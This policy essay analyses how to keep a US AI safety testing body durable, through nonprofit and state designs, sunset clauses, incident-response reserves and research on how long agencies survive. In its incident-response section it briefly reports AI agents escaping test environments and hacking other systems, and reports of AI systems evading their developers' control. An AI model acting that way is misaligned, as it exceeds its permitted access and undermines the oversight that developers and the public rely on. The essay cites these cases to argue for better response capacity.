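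In May 2025 the House passed a reconciliation bill that would have closed the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, moved its work to the SEC and ended the fee that funds it. The Senate parliamentarian found in June that the provision broke the Byrd rule, and senators dropped it. A month later the board's chair, Erica Williams, who had overseen record fines, resigned at the SEC chairman's request. In early 2026 the SEC installed a new chair and three other new members, and the board's budget fell by about 9%, to $362 million. A pooled assessment fund for AI would be vulnerable in the same ways.

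The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute looks the safest of the three. The Affordable Care Act created it in 2010, and Republicans spent years trying to repeal that law. The institute's funding law expired in September 2019, but Congress renewed it for ten years that December, and Trump signed the renewal. Opponents also had less to attack, because the institute's founding law forbids it to recommend treatments using a threshold of cost per year of healthy life.

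But the institute's method of appointment is untested. The head of GAO chooses the governors, so the design replaces many political appointments with one very important one. Gene Dodaro held that post from before the institute opened until December 2025 and chose every set of governors. The president nominates a permanent successor after a commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates, and the Senate confirms the choice for 15 years. A new head hostile to the institute could fill a third of the governors' seats every two years and so have a majority within four.

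### The forms still open to AI safety

Nonprofit status alone does not protect a body from the president. Congress founded the US Institute of Peace in 1984 as an independent nonprofit, with legal limits on removing its appointed directors. Trump dismissed them in March 2025, and the officials who remained on the board replaced the institute's president and gave away its headquarters. Judge Beryl Howell ruled that Trump had "no constitutional authority" to do this (JURIST, *US federal judge rules Trump lacks authority to dismantle US Institute*, 2025).

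In the D.C. Circuit's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025), three judges suspended a lower court's ruling. They applied a test under which a corporation is part of the government if a special law creates it, it serves governmental objectives, and the government keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. They also found that the institute exercised executive power by brokering peace talks and funding foreign leaders and scholars.

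**A nonprofit without enforcement powers** can avoid that result if the government appoints only a minority of its board. Congress would authorise the body by name, as it did not do for Natcast, and let universities, scientific academies or the trustees themselves fill most seats. The body could test models and publish the results, but it could not demand access to a model, fine a developer or license auditors, as the draft Great American AI Act would have the US centre do, because *Slaughter* places those powers under the president.

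That sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, since the US centre can't compel anyone now. Congress could also split the work, leaving licensing and enforcement with the Commerce Department and testing with the nonprofit. A hostile secretary could then ignore the test results but couldn't suppress them. The public would lose some control over the testers, and the nonprofit might struggle to get classified information. It would still need money, too. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting contested Trump's attempt to dismiss three of its directors in 2025, and Congress then took away its funding.

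**A grant-making board** modeled on the medical institute would pay others to do the testing. If one laboratory softened its findings to please a developer, the others could contradict it. The board would be slower and have less direct control, and each grantee would need its own computing power and access to models. The board's legal position is also less certain than a pure research body's. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court treated deciding who qualified for public campaign money as work for properly appointed federal officers. A court could treat choosing AI grant recipients the same way, which would leave governors named by the head of GAO vulnerable.

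Roberts did write that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own functions, so another option is **a testing body that reports to Congress**. Congress could still close such a body, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment. The office advised legislators on new technology from the 1970s under a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. In 1995 a new Republican majority ended its funding of about $22 million a year, and the office closed.

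**A state body** is not subject to *Slaughter*, because the ruling concerns the president's powers and state constitutions define those of governors. In California, for example, only the legislature can remove a member of the utilities commission, by a two-thirds vote. California's privacy agency, which voters created in 2020, has no removal protection. The governor names two of its five members, and the attorney general, a state senate committee and the speaker of the assembly name one each. All four can dismiss their own appointees at any time, but none appoints a majority. The ballot measure that created the agency also guaranteed it $10 million a year, the amount Congress has been giving the US centre, with adjustments for inflation. A state testing body built this way would lack national reach and probably access to classified work.

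An American president cannot dismiss a foreign body, but that body's own government may still threaten it. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has no statutory basis, so a British minister could redirect it much as the Commerce Department redirected the US centre. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts, is a better model because the chancellor cannot appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of a House of Commons committee. Australia's clean energy corporation had another safeguard, since ministers could not order its board to make or refuse a particular investment.

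A foreign testing body would have no authority over American developers, who would share their models voluntarily and might stop if Washington objected. American voters would have no say in what it tested. It would be most useful for publishing its own results if the US centre's stayed secret.

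## Sunset clauses and renewal dates

A *sunset clause* ends a law, tax or programme on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Such a clause can end the law behind a testing body no matter who appoints the body's board. All three House texts that would put the US centre into law contain one. This helps a hostile government, which can let the law lapse by delaying its renewal (route 2). But an end date can also win votes for a new law, so people who want a statutory AI safety body may have to accept one.

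### What can expire

A sunset clause can apply to a tax, permission to spend, legal powers or the whole body. Superfund kept spending from its balance for almost eight years after its taxes expired, but a body that loses permission to spend has to stop most work at once, however much money its account holds.

Losing its authorisation can have little effect on a programme. Congress gives hundreds of billions of dollars a year to programmes whose authorisation has expired, and the US centre has spent its $10 million a year without ever having one. An office that tests models by agreement could also run on appropriations alone, but one that compels companies to act could not, because an appropriation pays inspectors without giving them the right to enter a plant.

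A hostile government can also put end dates on rules it inherited. An executive order of April 2025 told energy agencies to do this, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission set 5 December 2026 as the end date for a variety of its regulations. The order allows extensions of up to five years at a time. In early November the commission sent the White House budget office a new rule, and the Chemical Facility Security News post *FERC Sends ‘Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting’ Final Rule to OMB* (2026) suggests that it will extend some of the dates. A government could also put end dates on any binding rules that an AI body wrote, even if the body's own statute had none.

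### The argument over temporary laws

*Temporary Legislation* (2007), by the law professor Jacob Gersen, makes the best-known case for end dates. Congress knows little about a new risk when it first legislates on it, and a temporary law makes it decide again after a few years of evidence. Gersen thinks laws about newly recognised risks should normally be temporary, and advanced AI is a clear example of such a risk. A testing threshold that Congress wrote in 2027 would probably look outdated by 2030.

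An end date also moves bargaining power from the president to Congress. Congress can let a temporary power expire, but to take back one it has granted permanently, it needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

Sunset clauses seem to help bills pass, though it is hard to say by how much. Sponsors often add one because a bill is already in trouble, so simply comparing bills with and without them would mislead. *Sunsets and federal lawmaking* (Fagan and Bilgel, 2015) tries to correct for this using bills from the 110th Congress (2007 to 2008) and the number of children each legislator had. It assumes that family size affects a bill's chances only through the choice to include an end date. The paper estimates the average effect on the chance of passage at 60%, and at about 20% for the bills that actually had end dates. The lower figure is more relevant because it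 describes the bills whose sponsors chose a sunset clause, but it still depends on a strong assumption about family size.

The law professor Rebecca Kysar (2011) doubts the learning argument. She argues that legislators are unlikely to know which laws should expire, or when, and that supporters of temporary laws understate their drawbacks. One drawback is that each renewal gives someone a chance to block the law or demand something in return for letting it pass. If each renewal had a 90% chance of passing on time, a body with a three-year term would need three renewals to reach its twelfth year, and would have a 73% chance of getting there without a gap. A body with a six-year term would need only one renewal, so its chance would be 90%.

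In *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, the law professor Jason Oh argues that renewal of a temporary policy depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would return without it, not on the temporary policy itself. A popular programme can therefore lapse if one well-placed senator is content to do without it.

### Chemical plants: the rules that lapsed

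In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security began to regulate security at plants holding chemicals that terrorists could use, under a programme called the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. High-risk plants had to write security plans that met 18 standards and check their staff against the government's terrorist watchlist. The programme's authority was due to end in late July 2023.

The House voted 409 to 1 to extend the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) for two years. On 26 July 2023 Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected when colleagues tried to bring the bill up in the Senate. He said the rules burdened businesses and duplicated other federal programmes. There was some evidence of duplication. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) reports that GAO found some duplicate requirements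 in six of the eight other programmes it examined. The next day the Senate passed an $886 billion defence bill by 86 votes to 11 and left until September, and CFATS expired. MCAC's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess* (2023) reports that the chemical distributors' association had lobbied for renewal.

The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had run the programme, stopped inspections at once. Its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet* told plants that CISA could no longer make them follow their security plans. CISA still offers voluntary advice. GAO's *Chemical Security*, from September 2026, found that CISA still had 214 people working on the chemical sector in fiscal 2024, after the lapse, but only 52 in fiscal 2025.

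Plants can keep their fences and guards, but they can't search the watchlist themselves. CISA officials and companies told GAO that this was the biggest problem since the programme ended. More than three years after the lapse, Congress has not restored the programme.

### Cyber threats: extension by the month

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or each other. It expired on 30 September 2025, the day before a government shutdown began. The law that ended the shutdown on 12 November revived it until 30 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. After it lapsed again for a few days, a spending law of 3 February extended it to 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively from the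 first lapse, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that shared information during the first, six-week gap could not have counted on this retroactive protection at the time.

The September stopgap moved the cyber information-sharing law's expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December the House released another stopgap, running to 19 March 2027, that would extend the law again, according to Matishak (2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House*).

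Almost everyone involved wants a long renewal of the law on sharing cyber threat information. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously to renew it until 2035, and the Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a renewal lasting several years. Business groups want a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill (Starks (2026), *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*), and 35 of them joined the campaign (DiMolfetta (2026), *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*).

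Rand Paul, now chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the Act, has held up its renewal. He wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, and told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he would support a long renewal if he got it. The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, has accused him of confusing the Act with the agency that shares its initials. Paul's concern about free speech may be sincere, but it has little to do with sharing data on cyberattacks.

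The damage so far looks modest. Michael Daniel, who heads an alliance of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have put off organisations that were considering sharing data or sharing more of it. An AI testing body near the end of its term would probably also find it hard to sign up new developers or recruit anyone who would have to move for the job.

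The other drawback is that Congress has spent more than a year arguing about whether to keep the Act instead of how to improve it. Daniel wants new definitions to cover *distillation attacks*, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. This counts against Gersen's argument, because the expiry date was supposed to prompt that kind of update.

### Terrorism insurance: renewed before the deadline

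After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism in commercial property policies. Building projects stalled because lenders required that coverage (Insurance Journal, *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee*, 2026). In late 2002 Congress agreed that the government would share insurers' losses from a large attack. It renewed this program in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019.

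The programme lapsed once, on 31 December 2014, after Senator Tom Coburn blocked its renewal. Congress revived it twelve days later with the first law of the new session.

The current term of the federal terrorism insurance backstop runs to the end of 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it, according to APPA, a trade association for public power utilities. The Senate passed its own version on 28 September without a recorded vote, fifteen months before the deadline (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two versions differ, and House leaders scheduled the bill for the week of 7 December (Newsroom America).

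The government has never paid a claim under the programme, so its value lies in the promise to pay. Businesses start to lose the benefit of that promise well before the end date, because insurance contracts and building projects run past it. In June, eighteen months before the programme could lapse, an insurers' lobbyist quoted by Carrier Management (2026) said companies were already writing cover that allowed for a lapse.

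### Texas: an end date for almost everything

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and more than thirty states followed, though several later abandoned theirs. Texas has kept its version since 1977. Texas law gives most agencies an end date, usually twelve years away. Before that date, the staff of a commission of ten legislators and two members of the public review the agency and recommend whether to keep it. If the legislature doesn't pass a bill to continue the agency, it has up to a year to wind down.

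The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews, after which the legislature abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (7% of reviews) and merged or transferred another 54 (9%). As shares of agencies, both figures would be higher, because the commission has reviewed many agencies more than once. Abolishing an agency doesn't always end its work. In 2025 the legislature abolished the Texas Lottery Commission and gave the lottery to the state's licensing department.

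The commission has been better at changing agencies than at closing them. Since 2001, about 80% of its recommendations to the legislature have become law. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, objects that must-pass bills give special interests a way to expand agencies.

Each session, Texas legislators also pass a "safety net" bill that postpones the end dates of agencies whose own renewal bills are late. In 2017 Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who runs the state senate, used that bill as leverage for two unrelated measures, one of them a bill on which toilets transgender people could use (Texas Tribune (2017)). The agency bills failed, and the governor had to call a special session to save the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors. Legislators renewed the board that August, as the Associated Press (2017) reported, but the toilet bill failed. In 2019 legislators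 failed to renew the plumbing board, and the governor kept it running by executive order (Texas Tribune's *Lt. Gov. Dan Patrick says he won’t doom police regulating agency* (2021)).

### Why some laws lapse and others don't

| | Organised supporters | Deadline tied to a must-pass law | Who notices a lapse first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant rules | Chemical distributors | No | Security managers at the plants | Lapsed in 2023, still not renewed |
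| Cyber threat sharing | 35 business groups | Yes, stopgap funding bills | Companies' lawyers | At least two lapses, then short extensions |
| Terrorism insurance | Insurers, builders, utilities | Sometimes, as in 2019 | Lenders, long before the date | Renewed four times, one lapse of 12 days |
| Texas agencies | Usually the licensed profession | Yes, the "safety net" bill | Anyone who needs a licence | Legislators renew most of them |

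All four programmes had organised supporters, so lobbying alone can't explain the differences. Lobbying probably still matters, because a programme with nobody asking for renewal would do worse than any of these.

A must-pass bill keeps a law in force, but usually only until the bill expires. In September 2026, the stopgap funding bill that extended the cyber Act also extended EPA's authority to charge chemical companies fees (Bergeson 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). These short renewals keep a programme from being forgotten, but they are too short to plan around, and the programme can still lapse in a shutdown.

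The visible damage from a lapse fits the results best, and it fits Oh's theory too. Without the terrorism backstop, building projects would stall in nearly every state, which hardly any legislator could accept. Ending the chemical rules meant plants would have no federal inspectors, which Paul preferred. The cyber Act falls in between. Paul doesn't need it to end, but he can tolerate short extensions for longer than the companies would like, which gives him leverage. Four cases can't settle the matter, and a different senator in 2023 might have changed the outcome of one.

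An AI testing body seems vulnerable in the same way as the chemical rules, because no loans would fall through immediately if its powers lapsed. Offering developers a service might not save it, since the chemical rules lapsed even though they gave plants watchlist checks that they could get nowhere else. The body would be safer if a lapse also ended something companies rely on every day, such as legal protection for the information they share with it.

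### Other kinds of end date

The mildest option is a review without expiry. The Texas commission now does this often. In its 2024–25 round, the legislature could not abolish nine of the 12 bodies under review, including several river authorities. Legislators still adopted 76% of the commission's recommendations, close to the long-run figure of 80%, so the threat of closure may not be what makes them act. Most of the commission's members are legislators who can vote for their own proposals, an advantage a federal reviewer would lack.

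An automatic extension keeps a law in force for a fixed time if Congress misses the renewal date. The General Education Provisions Act gives expiring federal education programmes one extra year in this way. Surveillance under Section 702, which lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications through American companies, also has extra time, but for a different reason. According to Matishak, the authority expired earlier in 2026, but the surveillance can continue until March 2027 because a court's yearly certification is still in effect.

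Drafters sometimes try to keep end dates away from elections, when legislators are campaigning and the calendar is crowded. This is sensible but gives limited protection, because funding lapses unless it is renewed. One hostile chamber, president or committee chair can block renewal in any year, and nobody can know in 2027 who will be in control in 2030.

A better use of the calendar is to put an election between the expiry date and the day the body loses its powers. Any gap of two and a half years contains a congressional election and leaves the new Congress at least about four months to act. The cyber Act shows why this might help. Three short extensions carried it past the November 2026 elections, and Matishak reports that Maggie Hassan, a Democrat who co-sponsored a ten-year renewal, is likely to take over Paul's committee in January.

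Drafters can also set different end dates for the fee and the body's powers. If the fee lasts longer, staff still get paid while Congress debates renewing the powers, and if the powers last longer, annual appropriations can fill the gap. But two dates also give opponents two chances to block or bargain. A single date has some merit when payers badly want what the fee buys, as drug companies do with their five-year fee renewals, but AI developers who pay for a testing body might be glad to see the fee end.

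### A three-year authorisation for an AI safety body

If Congress passed the draft Great American AI Act in March 2027 without changing its three-year term, the centre's authority would end in March 2030, fourteen months after a new president took office. The centre would lose its power to license auditors and charge fees, and companies would no longer have to send it reports of serious incidents. Testing by agreement could continue inside NIST if Congress kept appropriating money for it. The override of state laws would end the same day as the centre's authority.

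I would make only part of the law temporary. The duty to test models and publish the results would have no end date, nor would the core budget that pays for it. Instead, an outside reviewer such as the National Academies, which advise the government on science, would report on the work every three years. These reports would provide the learning Gersen argues for without the threat of closure. Licensing, incident reporting and the override would still expire, because those are policy choices that a new majority should be able to revisit.

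The expiring part should end on 30 September 2030, so that Congress can attach its renewal to the spending bills it has to pass around then. The first review should be due a year earlier. If Congress missed the 2030 deadline, incident reporting and the fee that pays for it would continue automatically until 30 September 2033. A hostile president elected in 2028 could not end them within a four-year term by stalling renewal, and would need a new law or one of the routes that don't go through Congress.

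The override of state laws should not be extended automatically. Developers who wanted a single national rule would then have to ask Congress to renew the override in 2030, and legislators who wanted to keep the centre's other powers could insist on renewing everything together. Congress could still renew the override alone, and some developers would ask it to.

The fee should last a year longer than the duties it pays for. If the reporting system closed in 2033, the centre could afford to archive the reports, protect companies' secrets and hand over open cases. The chemical programme had no such period. When it closed, CISA shut the portal for vetting staff and could no longer validate the credentials it had already issued.

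Opponents would fairly point out that a three-year term with an automatic three-year extension is effectively a six-year law, and the sponsors might lose some of the votes that a short term wins. If the sponsors had to compromise, they could drop the automatic extension and accept a lapse in 2030, provided that the testing duty stayed permanent. Congress can restart a reporting system with a new law and a web form, but a team of testers would take years to rebuild.

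## Standing reserves for AI incident response

Congress can restart a lapsed reporting system months later, but responding to an AI incident takes money immediately. If an AI agent starts breaking into hospital networks on a Saturday, responders need computing power, contractors and travel money that weekend. Most research can still be done if its funding arrives a month late, but response money that late would mostly fund an account of what went wrong.

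A *standing reserve* is money that a legislature sets aside before an incident happens. The longer it goes unspent, the more wasteful it looks, even when an incident is close. A hostile government can take the money without arguing that AI is safe, by pointing to a balance that has sat untouched for four years and offering to spend it on something popular, as legislatures have done with trust funds.

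### What the money would pay for

Incident response starts when someone receives a report. From January 2027, New York will require developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to its oversight office within 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. California already requires developers to report to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

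New York asks developers for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether they were using the model internally. Investigators would also need evidence and resources such as the developer's logs, access to the model and enough computing power to reconstruct what happened. Someone then has to contain the damage by cutting off the model's access and warning others with the same weakness. Victims such as clinics and school districts may also need help to rebuild their systems. Neither state's law sets money aside for this work, and New York's charge on developers covers only the cost of administering its Act.

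In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters noted in a December report on European plans to investigate the two companies. In cases like these, the developer has the logs, while the owner of the hacked system may not know that an AI caused the damage. Developers this large can afford to investigate their own incidents, but the public then has to rely on their account.

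A reserve can't produce trained responders quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged US centre with an emergency unit that could warn the president directly and use pre-negotiated access to models. The centre would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, funded mainly by ordinary appropriations. A reserve could be smaller because it would pay only for the extra contractors, computing and travel needed during an incident.

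### Four existing reserves

| Reserve | What opens it | Who releases the money | Size | How it is refilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil spill emergency account | A spill, or a serious threat of one | Coast Guard, once the White House budget office has apportioned it | $50 million a year, plus advances | The main oil spill fund, from taxes and polluters |
| Cyber Response and Recovery Fund | A declared "significant incident" | Homeland security secretary | $100 million over five years | Congress, with nothing scheduled after fiscal 2026 |
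| Infectious diseases reserve | A declared health emergency, or one that looks imminent | Health secretary | $50 million at the start | Yearly appropriations and emergency laws |
| Disaster Relief Fund | A declared disaster or emergency | President | Tens of billions | Yearly appropriations and emergency laws |

**Oil spills.** The president can make $50 million a year available for oil spills without an appropriation, and the Coast Guard can draw advances from the main fund, according to the Federal Emergency Management Agency's training page *Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund*. The officer in charge at a spill can get money at any hour, before anyone has settled who is to blame. The Coast Guard then bills the polluter and pays what it recovers back into the fund, according to its page *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund (OSLTF)*.

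The account was used heavily in fiscal 2026. The budget office's release documents, in OpenOMB's *Oil Spill Recovery*, show a $75 million advance to clean up after an August 2025 explosion at Smitty's Supply, a Louisiana lubricants company. A later OpenOMB document shows another $45 million for spills around the country. Together, the two advances exceed the limit of $100 million a year given on FEMA's page, probably because the limit applies to each advance. The budget office released both, but a hostile budget office could have delayed them.

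Applying the same cost recovery to AI incidents would require a law making developers liable for response costs. Even then, the government might have nobody to bill if someone caused an incident by anonymously running a freely downloadable model.

The infrastructure law of November 2021 created the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund and gave it $20 million a year for five years. Title 6 of the U.S. Code lets the homeland security secretary declare a significant incident only after finding that one has happened or is about to, and that other resources are probably insufficient. The secretary can't delegate the decision, and a declaration lasts at most 120 days unless renewed.

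Getting money out of the fund has been hard. In November 2022 the White House budget office blocked that year's instalment until five business days after the department submitted a plan for using it, according to OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2022). The White House's *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows that the fund still held $80 million at the end of fiscal 2025, which was all the money from its first four years. During those years, the February 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare disrupted pharmacies and hospitals across the country. The budget estimates that the department will commit $20 million in fiscal 2026.

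Nobody had used the fund's preparatory powers either. The law lets the secretary sign standby contracts with incident responders before an incident is declared, and this is the feature most worth copying for AI. The money expires on 30 September 2028 and the power to declare an incident ends six weeks later, so a hostile government could let both lapse without acting.

**Infectious diseases.** In February 2016 President Obama asked Congress for money to fight the Zika virus, and Congress took until late September to provide it. Two years later Congress created the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The health secretary can use the fund without declaring an emergency if one seems imminent and could threaten Americans' health or national security.

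The fund helped pay for the 2019 Ebola response. In late January 2020 the health department told Congress it might spend up to $105 million from the fund on the new coronavirus, and within weeks it was looking for more money in other accounts. On 6 March President Trump signed an $8.3 billion emergency law, which included $300 million for the fund. The fund was tiny compared with what the pandemic cost, but it gave the department money for about six weeks while Congress debated.

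**Disasters.** The Disaster Relief Fund is by far the largest of the four and runs short most often. When its balance falls below $3 billion, FEMA limits spending to lifesaving work, according to *FEMA Implements Immediate Needs Funding*, a notice from the International Association of Emergency Managers. The Congressional Research Service's *Disaster Relief Fund State of Play* (2025) reports that FEMA imposed such limits in ten of the years from 2003 to 2024. FEMA imposed them again in April 2026. The limits in fiscal 2023 postponed about $8 billion of commitments to fiscal 2024, and those in fiscal 2024 postponed about $9.5 billion to fiscal 2025.

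Much of the shortage comes from how FEMA calculates its budget request. The request covers the ten-year average cost of ordinary disasters and the continuing cost of past catastrophes, but leaves out new disasters costing more than $500 million. For those, FEMA relies on Congress to approve extra money.

FEMA's disaster relief fund fell from about $30 billion at the end of December to $9.6 billion in February 2026, according to Roll Call's *Disaster relief fund threatened as partial shutdown takes hold* (2026). A stopgap law had provided $22.5 billion, and FEMA lost access to that money when the law expired. An AI reserve should therefore hold money that remains available until spent.

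### How big should an AI reserve be?

Suppose AI incidents happen twice a year on average, each costs $10 million to handle, and one incident doesn't make another more likely. The *Poisson distribution* then gives the chance of any number of incidents in a year:

chance of exactly n incidents = 2ⁿ × e⁻² ÷ n!

Here e is about 2.718, and n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. The chances of zero to five incidents are 13.5%, 27.1%, 27.1%, 18.0%, 9.0% and 3.6%, which add up to about 98%. A $50 million reserve covers five incidents, so if someone refilled it every year, it would be enough in about 98% of years. The average refill would be a little under $20 million.

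The weakest assumption is that incidents are independent. Developers often release models with similar abilities within weeks of each other, and one flaw in a model used by thousands of organisations could cause several incidents at once. If four years in five averaged one incident and the other averaged six, the long-run average would still be two a year, but the reserve would run out much more often.

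| Reserve | Years covered if incidents are independent | Years covered if incidents cluster |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 68% | 75% |
| $50 million | 98% | 89% |
| $90 million | over 99.9% | 98% |

With clustering, the $50 million reserve falls short about one year in nine, instead of one in sixty. Getting back to 98% takes $90 million. (The smallest reserve does slightly better with clustering because more years are quiet.)

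The average number of incidents can also rise. FEMA recorded three new catastrophic disasters from fiscal 2013 to 2016 and twelve from 2021 to 2024. If AI incidents also quadrupled, to eight a year, $50 million would be enough in only 19% of years. Costs vary too, and the Smitty's Supply cleanup alone needed a $75 million advance. The calculation behind the 98% figure is therefore useful mainly for showing that a reserve sized for the average year, $20 million, would fall short about one year in three even under favourable assumptions.

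### Who may declare an AI incident?

A reserve of any size is useless if the person who can release the money is unwilling to. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems evading their developers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, according to ABC News. An official who declared a serious AI incident soon afterwards would be announcing that self-policing had failed, which is a reason not to declare one.

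Disaster aid shows how much presidential discretion can matter. The Associated Press' *Trump is taking longer to approve disaster aid* (2026) found that Americans routinely wait weeks or months for the president's approval, and that he refuses Democratic states more often. But *FEMA won’t help Texans after July 2026 floods* (Foxhall, 2026) reports that the administration also refused aid to Texas, which has a Republican governor, and told states to lead their own disaster response. Some refusals reflect a sincere view about what the federal government should pay for, and a president could take the same view of AI incidents.

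The cyber fund would be an unreliable substitute. An AI agent's break-in could qualify as a significant incident if it harmed the economy or public confidence, but the homeland security secretary would still have to declare it. The strict conditions serve a purpose, because an official with easy access to emergency money might declare too many emergencies. But while the secretary must publish a declaration within 72 hours, the law doesn't require an explanation for refusing to make one.

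The oil spill rules have two safeguards against a reluctant official. Money becomes available after a spill without a declaration, and the U.S. Code's *Uses of Fund* (2020) lets the fund pay for cleanup by a governor or a designated state official. An AI law could similarly release up to $1 million for an investigation automatically when an incident is reported to New York or California. Larger sums would need approval from either the director of the US centre or the governor of an affected state, whom the president can't dismiss. If both refused, they would have to publish their reasons within 72 hours.

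Automatic payments would sometimes go to false alarms, but in the sizing example ten false alarms would cost no more than one real incident. The payments would also depend on New York sharing its reports, which are exempt from public disclosure. Its office may pass them to other government bodies but isn't required to.

California counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but an agent that left a test environment and hacked a company without hurting anyone might not qualify. So instead of relying on state definitions, a federal reserve would need its own trigger that covers unauthorised access to someone else's system, even if no one is injured. The system's owner should also be able to report the break-in, because the developer may have reasons to keep quiet.

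## Political supporters and back-up payers

A levy, a statute or a reserve lasts only as long as enough people with influence would object to losing it. Political scientists have studied which American agencies and programmes governments closed, when, and who was in power.

### How long agencies last

Government agencies, which scholars used to describe as almost immortal, often close. In the 1970s Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended, but his method missed any that were created and closed between his two snapshots, in 1923 and 1973. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) avoided this by listing 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 (59%) had ended by the end of 1997. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, in The Wilson Quarterly, also gives 59%, but Lewis's own article prints 62%.

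Lewis then estimated the *hazard rate*, the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. His statistical model estimates how much each political condition multiplies that chance, without assuming how the chance changes as an agency ages.

| Condition | Yearly risk of termination |
|---|---|
| President from a different party than when the agency began | About 67% higher |
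| One party holds the presidency and Congress | About twice as high |
| One party had full control at the start, and the other has it now | More than three times as high |
| Congress created the agency by statute | About half as high as for agencies created by executive action |

The US centre has been poorly placed since January 2025, with no statute and a president from the other party, whose party also controls Congress. That single-party control will end in January, when Democrats take over the majority (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). If the averages in Lewis apply, this change alone would roughly halve the centre's yearly risk.

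The estimate for statutes supports passing the bills to put the centre into law, but it probably overstates how much a law helps an agency last. Congress tends to write statutes for agencies it already likes, and some of those would have lasted without one.

An agency's risk of being closed also changes with age. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) reanalysed 398 of the same agencies and found that the risk started low, rose to a peak and then declined. This pattern fits neither of the two older theories the paper tested. One held that agencies get steadily safer as they build ties with the groups they serve, and the other implied that they get less safe because the coalition that created them breaks up. Carpenter and Lewis explain the pattern by how politicians learn. Politicians hear about an agency mainly when something goes wrong, which is rare, and closing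 one is costly and hard to undo, so they wait for evidence.

The date of the peak is much less certain. The article's abstract gives year five and its conclusion gives year 12, while one of its models can't distinguish year two from year five. For the US centre, founded in 2023, the peak could fall anywhere between 2025 and 2035. That range is too wide to plan around, but the centre's survival so far is little evidence that it will be safe in the next presidential term.

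Carpenter and Lewis also found that the government closed fewer agencies when the budget deficit was large. Closing an agency costs money at first, and the government usually transfers its duties to another agency. Governments therefore seem to close agencies for reasons other than savings, so the centre's small budget offers it little protection. From 1989 to 2012, British ministers similarly tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, whether or not those agencies had met their targets. Agencies that relied less on budget appropriations were somewhat safer.

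### Programmes change more often than they end

Programmes last longer than the agencies that run them. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed federal domestic programmes created from 1971 to 2003 and found that they were more at risk once the party balance in Congress had shifted away from that of the Congress that enacted them. The political scientist Eric Patashnik gave their numbers on a Niskanen Center podcast. In each of its first ten years, a programme has about a 1% chance of ending outright and a 4% to 5% chance of either ending or changing form. About 15% end within 20 years.

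A yearly risk of 4% to 5% adds up to between 34% and 40% over a decade. Most of that is the risk of change, which is three or four times as common as abolition. The US centre, for example, was overhauled in 2025 but not abolished. Lewis would not have counted the overhaul as a termination, because his definition requires a new location as well as a new name and new functions, and the centre stayed inside NIST. Survival statistics therefore understate the danger from a government that keeps a body and redirects it (route 8).

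Patashnik also cited work by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead on laws that Congress later repealed. Laws backed by the whole majority party were more likely to be repealed than laws backed by half of each party, even when the vote totals were similar. This is the best evidence for waiting until a bill for the centre has votes from both parties.

### Why some reforms last

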